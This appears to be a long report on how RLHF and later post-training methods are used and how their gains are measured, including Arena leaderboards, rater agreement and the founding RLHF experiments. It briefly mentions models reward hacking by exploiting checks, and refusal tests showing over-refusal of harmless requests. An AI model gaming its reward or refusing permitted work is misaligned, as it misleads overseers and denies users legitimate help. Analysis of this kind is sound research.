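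| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Not specified; the related Nemotron 3 Super had an RLHF stage | Not specified | Yes |
| DeepSeek, V4 | April 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified for V4; yes for V3 and R1 |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | February 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; reinforcement learning in three stages |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks |
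| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Not specified | Yes, a model marks answers against rubrics | Yes |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | Not in the DPO stage, which used synthetic pairs | No judge for the DPO pairs; the larger model's answer counted as better | Yes |

Every lab in the table uses reinforcement learning, but that alone is not evidence that they use RLHF. GLM-5, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. One would expect the general stage to use preferences, since few everyday requests have an answer that a program can check, but the review's short summary does not describe the reward.

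### How the recipes changed

InstructGPT's recipe of 2022 depended on people for both its example answers and its rankings. Developers changed the later steps first.

Meta's Llama 2, from July 2023, was still an RLHF model in the narrow sense. After supervised fine-tuning, Meta ran several rounds of RLHF using rejection sampling and PPO. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a single score, high helpfulness can offset the danger of answering a dangerous question. Separate scores let developers see that conflict and decide how to weigh it. Neither reward model was specifically for truthfulness.

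For Llama 3, a year later, Meta kept a reward model but dropped the reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, the language model wrote several answers to every prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta fine-tuned the language model on those answers and then applied DPO. Each new round started from the best models of the previous one. Llama 3 therefore counts as RLHF only in the broad sense. Interconnects' notes say that closed labs were using many stages of RLHF at the time, but give no source.

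Ai2, a much smaller organization than Meta, wanted to beat Llama 3's post-training results. Its Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term the Tülu 3 paper introduced. DeepSeek's V3, released a month later, also combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. At this point, both labs were adding verifiable rewards to a recipe that still relied heavily on imitation.

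DeepSeek-R1 reversed that balance in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length, and DeepSeek used it mainly to supply material for the full training run. For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a starting set of examples and ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It then sampled answers from the improved model, kept the good ones for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Timbers points out that supervised fine-tuning, previously a generally useful stage of its own, now mainly prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

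DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes at about the same time. According to Timbers, almost everyone except Ai2 dropped it and built preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning, through a reward model or in some other way. If Timbers is right, many recipes still include preference tuning but no longer have a separate stage for it, so a summary that lists only "general RL" would not show it.

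Olmo 3's example answers came largely from other companies' models, Qwen and DeepSeek, and differed a good deal from what Olmo's base model would have written. Lambert hypothesizes that Ai2 kept DPO because imitating such answers leaves rough edges, which DPO can smooth out. A lab that generates its examples from earlier versions of its own model has fewer rough edges, so DPO has less to add. On this account, DPO still works but became less useful to labs with the resources for a more elaborate process. Lambert expects that it would still help a team building its first recipe.

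DeepSeek developed its specialist recipes further over its next models. V3.1, in August 2025, combined a reasoning mode and a quick-answer mode in one model. For V3.2, in December, DeepSeek trained six specialists by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a general model on their answers, and then ran GRPO on a mixture of tasks. V4, in April 2026, combined more than ten specialists using multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi had introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash.

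Interconnects' notes give technical and organizational reasons for the change. Training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run is expensive and eventually leads to the see-saw effect. Separate teams can build specialists in parallel, each using a procedure it already understands. Lambert thinks a lab's organization chart explains a good deal about its recipe. He says the complexity of training Olmo 3 was already near the limit of what Ai2 could organize, which is partly why the recipe stayed simple.

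Not every lab distils its specialists in this way. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned one model on their written answers and finished with reinforcement learning, a sequence closer to R1's than to V4's. The notes on Kimi K2.5 record no mention of MOPD. Timbers says it is unclear how much better MOPD is than fine-tuning on the specialists' answers.

Nvidia used MOPD for Nemotron 3 Ultra in two rounds, with more than ten teachers. It reported that teachers trained very differently from the student gave poor guidance. Nvidia attributed this to the student writing text unlike what such a teacher usually produces, which makes the teacher's probabilities for that text unreliable. The problem arose because Nvidia was developing the teachers and the student at the same time. Timbers thought the results left a significant gap between student and teacher on most benchmarks,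 though Lambert found the table of results hard to interpret.

Because of these losses, a lab that trains one specialist thoroughly with RLHF might pass on only part of the benefit to the final model. Xiaomi's student model may be an example, since it lost almost four points on a creative writing test during distillation while gaining in mathematics, but one test of one model is weak evidence.

### Have preferences become less important?

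Lambert argues that in four years the field has moved on from almost every part of InstructGPT's recipe, at least judging by what is publicly known. Developers use few example answers written by people. Reward models still exist, but he thinks they are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks some human preference data is probably "still in the loop", with synthetic data playing a much bigger role, but he makes clear that this is a guess, and the table contains little that could confirm or refute it.

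The best argument for the change is that training against known answers can usefully continue for longer. Too much training against a reward model causes over-optimization. A check against a known answer has fewer errors to exploit, and Timbers says that R1's kind of training does not seem to level off as developers add computing power. A lab with more computing power will therefore tend to use it on tasks with checkable answers. Models can still exploit these checks, since a program that passes every test can be wrong, and Anthropic looks for reward hacking in its training environments for this reason.

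Timbers is less willing to dismiss preferences. He cites Nemotron 3 Super, a related Nvidia model. Nvidia gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another round on software engineering, and then what he calls a traditional RLHF stage. The company saw "pretty massive gains" from that last stage. Timbers suspects that labs dropped such stages partly because of fashion, without rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one part of the training process and measure what changes).

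The Nemotron result is useful because RLHF came last, after four rounds of other reinforcement learning, so any further gains were ones those rounds had not produced. But Timbers gives no figures, and a gain in one Nvidia model does not show what RLHF would add to V4 or GPT-6 Astra. To find out, a lab would have to train the same model with and without RLHF, using the same amount of computing power for both versions.

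Lambert agrees with part of this. He finds it remarkable how much a model can learn, including better mathematics, code and reasoning strategies, from only pairs of better and worse answers. They differ mainly in emphasis. Lambert describes where labs now put most of their effort, and Timbers doubts that the labs have tested whether the neglected part still helps.

Both views are compatible with labs using different rewards for different tasks. Verifiable rewards can't measure whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation suits a beginner. Those qualities require judgment from a person, a reward model or a language model with a rubric. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi used verifiable checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics for helpfulness and safety. A lab that does this still depends on preferences in the broad sense, but it may have stopped collecting human comparisons.

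### Is RLHF the dominant method?

"Dominant" could mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that most labs use RLHF, that it takes the largest share of the computing power used for post-training, or that it is the main way of making models helpful, truthful and harmless.

The public record leaves it unclear how many of the nine labs in the table use RLHF. Nvidia and Ai2 have clearly done preference tuning in the broad sense. Anthropic is a third if its workers' choices feed into training, which is the natural reading of "help improve our models". Xiaomi is a fourth if rubrics count. For RLHF in the narrow sense, Nvidia is the only clear case, and Ai2's Olmo 3 is the only model whose recipe clearly leaves it out, so anywhere from one to eight of the nine labs could be using it.

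Better-informed guesses about preference tuning would probably fall towards the upper end. Timbers, who has read many of the technical reports, describes preferences as a normal part of the reward in current recipes. It would also be odd for a company to sell a chatbot without training it on any judgment of which answers are better. That argument rests on plausibility, and it doesn't apply to RLHF in the narrow sense, because AI judges and rubrics can also provide those judgments.

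Secrecy also biases the evidence. Most of what is known about training recipes comes from developers that release their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the strongest models, disclose the least. Lambert limits his account of the industry's direction to "the people who share what their post-training details are". Timbers suggests that the largest labs may not need synthetic preference pairs like Olmo 3's, and Lambert adds that they may just not say whether they use them.

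Even detailed publications leave a lot unsettled. Lambert considers Chinese labs the most willing to share fine technical detail, and some of the details conflict. Timbers recalls that the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both recommend changing the temperature, a setting for how random a model's answers are, during reinforcement learning, but in opposite directions. Outsiders can see from a published recipe what a lab did, but they can rarely tell which steps were necessary, because few people have the resources to repeat the training without one of them.

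The share of computing power that goes to RLHF is even harder to determine. OpenAI and Anthropic do not break down computing power by type of reward in their training summaries, and Interconnects gives no such figures for the other labs. The notes call large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the "primary driver" of the R1 recipe, so RLHF is unlikely to use the largest share in recipes based on it.

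Reasoning tasks would take up more computing power even if developers gave both kinds of training equal attention. Suppose a model writes a million chat answers of 500 tokens each for a reward model to score, and a million attempts at mathematics problems of 20,000 tokens each for a program to check. The mathematics would require 40 times as much text, and the chat answers would account for less than 3% of the tokens. Yet the chat answers might determine most of what an ordinary user notices about the model. Training on them could therefore use a small share of the computing power and still have a large effect on tone, format and willingness to help.

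Spending on human comparisons is an equally poor guide. At the prices in Lambert's textbook, a million comparisons cost at least $1 million from people and less than $10,000 from a language model. A lab that handed nine-tenths of the work to a model would cut its bill by almost 90% and train on as many preferences. A fall in spending could therefore mean that a lab had replaced people with a model rather than given up preference tuning. Rising payments to data vendors would be ambiguous too, since vendors also supply the professional tasks that OpenAI describes.

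The idea that RLHF is the main way to achieve all three aims has the least support. Developers increasingly use different methods for different aims. Solar Open 2, for example, had separate specialists for human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when the model does not know). OpenAI describes adversarial training for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model learns to resist an automated attacker that tries to trick it. It also says reasoning helps its models follow specific safety policies. None of this rules out human comparisons at some stage, but OpenAI does not present them as the source of the model's safety.

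Some protection against harm comes from outside the trained model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they went through the same training. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. It limits direct access to Mythos to vetted users, for whom it relaxes some of those safeguards. OpenAI also adds classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful exchanges, to the models it releases. If either company believed that RLHF or any other training could ensure harmlessness, it would have little reason to add these safeguards.

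## How are the improvements measured?

Developers measure improvement in several ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. It might win most comparisons while making more factual errors, or refuse every dangerous request but also many harmless ones.

| Measurement | What evaluators record | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons by hired raters | Which of two answers a rater prefers | Helpfulness |
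| Public voting | Which of two anonymous answers a visitor prefers | Helpfulness |
| Language models as judges | Which answer another model prefers | Whatever the judge's instructions ask for |
| Question sets with known answers | Right, wrong or no answer | Accuracy |
| Counts of unsupported statements | Claims that a source or a search fails to support | Accuracy |
| Toxicity and refusal tests | Offensive wording, and which requests the model declines | Harmlessness |
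| Signals from product use | Ratings, retries, corrections, return visits | Satisfaction |

### Win rates and Elo points

The commonest result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. Suppose raters compare 200 pairs of answers and prefer the new model's answer in 120 of them. The win rate is 60%, and its 95% interval is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.07,$$

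or roughly 53% to 67%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons. The interval allows only for the luck of the draw, so it is no protection against biased raters or unrepresentative prompts. It also treats the comparisons as independent. If ten people produced all 200 from only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is larger.

Leaderboards usually convert win rates into Elo points, the scale used in chess. A win rate of $p$ corresponds to a gap of

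$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 60% win rate from 200 comparisons, with an interval from 53% to 67%, corresponds to a gain of about 70 Elo points, with an interval from about 20 to 120. Reporting only the 70-point gain makes the result look more precise than it is.

A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In AWS's GPT-J test, the RLHF version had 30 wins, 16 losses and 54 ties. Its win rate is 30% if ties count as failures to win, 57% if each tie counts as half a win, and 65% if ties are left out. The last two figures correspond to about 49 and 109 Elo points, so a win rate means little unless the developer explains how it treated ties.

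### How far raters agree

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers limits how well any reward model can predict one labeler's choice. Assume that every pair of answers has a majority view, and that each rater independently matches it with the same probability $q$. Two raters agree when both match the majority or both depart from it, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73, \qquad q \approx 0.84.$$

A reward model that always picked the majority's answer would predict a single rater's choice about 84% of the time. It could not do better without information about the rater.

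In practice some pairs are harder to judge than others, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. In the extreme case, raters all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but even a perfect reward model matches a rater's choice only 73% of the time. The highest possible accuracy for InstructGPT's reward models was therefore between 73% and 84%. They reached about 72%, which is roughly the rate at which two labelers agree.

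Disagreement among raters also pulls win rates towards 50%. If the majority prefers the new model's answer on 70% of prompts, but each rater agrees with the majority 84% of the time, the expected win rate is 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16, or about 64%.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes forms on which raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties. Developers commonly reduce these responses to a plain choice before they train the reward model, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

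### What raters overlook

Raters' preferences are a poor guide to accuracy if raters miss false statements or don't mind them much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested both possibilities. They had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and a different group rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though other crowdworkers had noticed them.

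In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
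|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, their lowest rate for any style, while the researchers found errors in 24.6%, their highest. The researchers checked about 300 answers, roughly 60 in each of five styles, so the difference between their own figures of 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is too large to be chance. The researchers were not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis, but bias could explain the gap only if they were wrong about most of the errors they found.

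Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. They called this finding preliminary because the models came from different companies and differed in other ways besides their use of RLHF.

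Raters found factual errors harder to judge than refusals, because a refusal is obvious from the response, while an error such as a wrong date takes a search to find. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Whose preferences count

The people who rate answers are rarely a representative sample of the people who use the product. To find out how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants held several conversations on topics they chose. In the first round of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four of 21 models.

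The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations where people could talk about anything. With random samples of 100 people, chance alone was enough to reorder the top ten.

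Kirk and colleagues estimated that in the US sample, even the most popular model would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people would still have preferred one of the other three.

These models date from 2023, so their places in the ranking no longer matter. The study also encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where they are most likely to disagree. A test of a coding assistant would probably find less variation. The sample was unusually broad, but it still consisted of English-speaking online workers and leaned towards white, Western and educated people. A win rate from one group of raters is evidence about similar people asking similar questions.

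Most participants said in advance that factual answers were important, but Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between such statements and the reasons people later gave for choosing an answer. Users saying in a survey that they value accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they vote for accurate answers.

### Public voting on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known public test of preference. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and has collected more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model, but it scores each model rather than each answer.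 These scores let it rank two models that visitors have never compared directly.

The leading models have very similar scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first for text in early September, with 1507 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tenth, with 1492. A 15-point gap means the first model should beat the tenth about 52% of the time. A direct test would need about 2,400 comparisons for its 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split.

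New entries have wider margins of error because they have fewer votes. Claude Fable 5.1 had a margin of ±11 points after 2,906 votes, whereas Fable 5 had ±5 after 27,189. In December 2025, an xAI model ranked first in LMArena's *Text Arena* with 377 votes and a margin of ±33 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 23.

People outside the labs write new prompts for Arena every day, so developers can't memorize the test. But visitors choose to take part, often can't check what they read, and may not resemble a product's users. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models ranked well above their positions in PRISM. The models on Arena also differ in size, training data and much else besides RLHF, so a high rank cannot show what RLHF contributed.

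Constantin reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, from selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, though it publishes its ranking code and some of its data.

### Private variants and The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can raise its score on a public leaderboard without improving its model if it enters many versions and publishes only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

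The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

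LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. A margin of ±11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5.6. Among 27 identical variants, the luckiest would on average score about two standard errors, or 11 points, too high. That would raise its predicted win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.6%, but 11 points is most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

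Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That explains the gap, but a developer allowed to keep the better score still benefits from the noise until new votes correct the score.

New votes will not remove the advantage if the variants really differ. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, though chance may account for part of that gap too. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if Arena's visitors represent the model's eventual users. But once a lab has used Arena votes to choose a version, the score is no longer an independent test of that choice.

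A leaderboard entry can differ from the released product, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version separately.

Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

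The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still let developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. If Arena collected a model's votes before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with scores that were high by luck. The rules don't include the fixed limit on variants or the compulsory publication of every result that Singh and colleagues had asked for.

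### Length and style

People tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Headings, bold type and lists can also win votes, so RLHF might raise a model's win rate by teaching it to write longer answers with more formatting but the same content.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction known as style control. It adds differences in style to the formula that predicts the vote:

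$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \cdots\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, and each $z$ is a difference between the two answers, such as in length or number of headings. The scores and the weights $w$ are both estimated from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage, and the model's score excludes it. Length-controlled win rates similarly estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

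The rankings changed when LMSYS applied the correction. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. When the same analysis corrected for emotional tone, Grok 3 and Meta's customized Llama 4 entry both fell in the rankings.

Style control can remove part of a real advantage, since a longer answer may be better because it covers something the shorter one left out. It also can't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. A gain that remains after style control is better evidence of improvement than one that disappears, but it may still come from those unmeasured features.

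Where and how quickly an answer appears on screen can also affect a vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes taken during ordinary chats favour the answer on the left, a bias Arena began correcting for in May 2026. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

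### Language models as judges

AI judgments are cheap enough that developers can collect many of them and make the margin of error very small. With 20,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around a 60% win rate extends less than one percentage point on either side. However, the interval does not reflect the judge's biases.

In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. A developer that uses its own model to compare its answers with a competitor's is therefore likely to overstate its lead. Using judges from several companies helps, as does showing each pair of answers in both orders.

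The problem is worse if the same judge supplied the training feedback, because the model should then win more of that judge's comparisons even if nobody else sees an improvement. Similarly, a rising reward-model score shows only that training raised the score, and it may be a sign of over-optimization.

Researchers can still use human raters to check a judge model. They have both compare the same few hundred pairs of responses, then see whether the two disagree in a consistent direction. Agreement is some evidence that the model reflects the raters' preferences, but not that the responses it prefers are accurate, because both may favor the same confidently stated mistake.

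### Question sets and counts of unsupported statements

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty because evaluators can grade an answer whether or not they like it. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. The two measure different failings, since a model can avoid popular myths without knowing many obscure facts.

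Scores depend on how evaluators treat a model that declines to answer. SimpleQA counts correct answers, incorrect answers and unattempted questions separately. Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions before RLHF and gets 40 right, then attempts only 50 of them afterwards and gets 35 right. Its overall score has fallen from 40% to 35%, but its wrong answers have dropped from 60 to 15, and it is right on 70% of the questions it attempts. A developer could report this as either a loss or a gain in accuracy. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so evaluators also need to check whether the answers are informative.

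Short questions are of limited use for measuring the accuracy of long answers. Evaluators can instead divide a long answer into separate claims and check each one, either against a document the model was supposed to use or by searching for evidence. They may report the number of false claims or the error rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. An answer with one false claim out of five has a 20% error rate, while a longer one with two out of twenty has a 10% error rate but twice as many false claims.

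In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes. Accuracy needed a separate adjustment because an ordinary vote measures which answer people prefer, not whether it is accurate.

### Toxicity and refusal tests

A toxicity test usually uses a classifier to score each of a model's answers for offensive language, as in AWS's GPT-J test. These scores can help detect insults and slurs, but they are a poor guide to dangerous content, since instructions for making a poison can be polite.

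Refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmful requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so a useful test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Suppose training raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95%, but also raises refusals of the harmless ones from 5% to 30%. A test with only harmful requests would show the improvement and miss the increase in unnecessary refusals.

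Raters' preferences can conflict with harmlessness. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals significantly lowered people's ratings, and Hosking and colleagues found the same for refusals of reasonable requests. A safer model may therefore lose comparisons because it refuses, which is one reason to report preference and safety separately.

### Signals from product use

Companies can also learn from what people do with a product. Lambert describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a ChatGPT screen where users pick the better of two answers. Many users never press a button, though, and those who do may not be typical.

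Users' behaviour produces more data than their ratings do, but the data need interpretation. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026 to test models on longer tasks, tracks signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and retries. A retry might mean that the answer was bad, or that the user liked it and wanted another version.

The way a signal is defined can reward the wrong behaviour. Arena's "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed the score in September 2026, explaining that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that was right the first time got no credit.

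### The comparison a sound claim needs

To find out what RLHF does, researchers need to compare the same model immediately before and after the RLHF stage, using the same prompts, settings and hidden instructions. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an instruction to sound cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% without any training.

The people or tests that judge a model should have played no part in its training. If the labelers who trained the reward model also judge the finished model, a win shows that it learned their preferences, which other people may not share. For the same reason, researchers should not evaluate the model with the training prompts, the reward model or the AI judge that supplied feedback, and they should not use the final test to pick the best of many versions.

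A gain after RLHF could come from the extra training alone, whatever the method. To help rule this out, developers can train a third version from the same starting model, for a similar amount, using another method such as imitation of good answers. If the RLHF version beats both the starting model and the third version, the gain is more likely to be due to RLHF itself. If other training stages follow, the developer should also test the final model, because those stages may undo the gain.

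Asking both versions the same questions also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions, and RLHF turns 50 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±1.6. If the researchers had given each version a different set of 1,000 questions, and about half the answers were right, the margin would be about ±4.4, too wide for a three-point rise to show that accuracy had changed.

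## Do people prefer the answers of RLHF models, and is RLHF the cause?

Hired raters preferred the RLHF model's answers in all three experiments that established the method for language models, often by wide margins. But each experiment either changed something else along with RLHF or compared the finished model with a weak alternative, which makes it harder to tell how much of the preference RLHF caused.

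### The founding experiments

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Reddit users often add short summaries to their long posts, which gave the team about 123,000 examples to imitate. The team fine-tuned its models on these summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labelers and used them for RLHF.

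Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap in labelers' preference between the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model and its imitation-only counterpart. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

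The supervised models learned from mediocre examples, the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers gave top marks to 23% of these summaries and to 20% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, so the model nearly matched the examples it was trained to imitate. The RLHF version, which was also trained on the labelers' own judgments, got top marks 45% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford the obvious control, a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries.

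InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from OpenAI customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

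GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it was a base model, while InstructGPT had been through both SFT and RLHF. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. SFT alone would probably have taught GPT-3 to do the same. Adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt, with no extra training, lowered InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71% (±4 points).

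Labelers who had produced no training data for InstructGPT preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had, so its win did not come only from pleasing the people who trained it. Both groups came from the same vendors, though, and neither had written the prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the third experiment, on Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers at every turn, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. The RLHF models were built from a model trained to act as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant, a technique called context distillation. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models to this starting model. They also preferred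 the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advised treating this result with caution. The starting model had not been through SFT on written answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement SFT could have achieved without RLHF.

The Anthropic team also checked whether RLHF made models less capable. It trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the scores of the small models. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better after RLHF when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained worked examples. RLHF may help a large model recognize what kind of answer a question needs, which worked examples would show it anyway. The team also noted that all the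 models learned from comparisons of answers by 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the large ones better.

### RLHF against SFT

OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the SFT model from which its RLHF stage had started. Labelers preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points). This is much better evidence for RLHF than the win over GPT-3, because the SFT model had already learned to answer requests.

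The RLHF model also learned from more data, since it used the labelers' rankings as well as their written answers, and its training took about 12 times as much computing power as the SFT model's. More passes over the same written answers would probably not have closed the gap, since the SFT model had already made 16. More examples would not necessarily have helped either. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both versions did slightly worse than the SFT model. A fairer test would have been to pay labelers for tens of thousands more good answers to customers' prompts and train the SFT model on those too, but neither the InstructGPT study nor the summarization study did this.

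Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that more human-written answers would have had limited value. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540. In a review of 180 examples, researchers found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by paid annotators. Meta moved its annotation budget to comparing answers and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

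The Llama 2 researchers also argued that comparisons might teach a model more than examples do. Even good annotators sometimes write poor answers, and a model that imitates them learns the poor ones too. Comparisons can also take a model further beyond the best writers than imitation can. As training went on, the model gradually stopped giving the worst answers, at least as measured by Meta's reward models.

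That last qualification applies to most of Meta's evidence. To follow progress from SFT through five versions of RLHF, Meta relied mainly on GPT-4 as a judge and on its own reward models, whose scores RLHF was also training the chat models to raise. GPT-4 preferred the last version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. In a separate test, people compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 other prompts. The Llama model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, a nearly even result. Unlike OpenAI, Meta reported no comparison by people of its SFT and RLHF models. The third RLHF version was also worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, until Meta added the best answers from previous versions to the training data.

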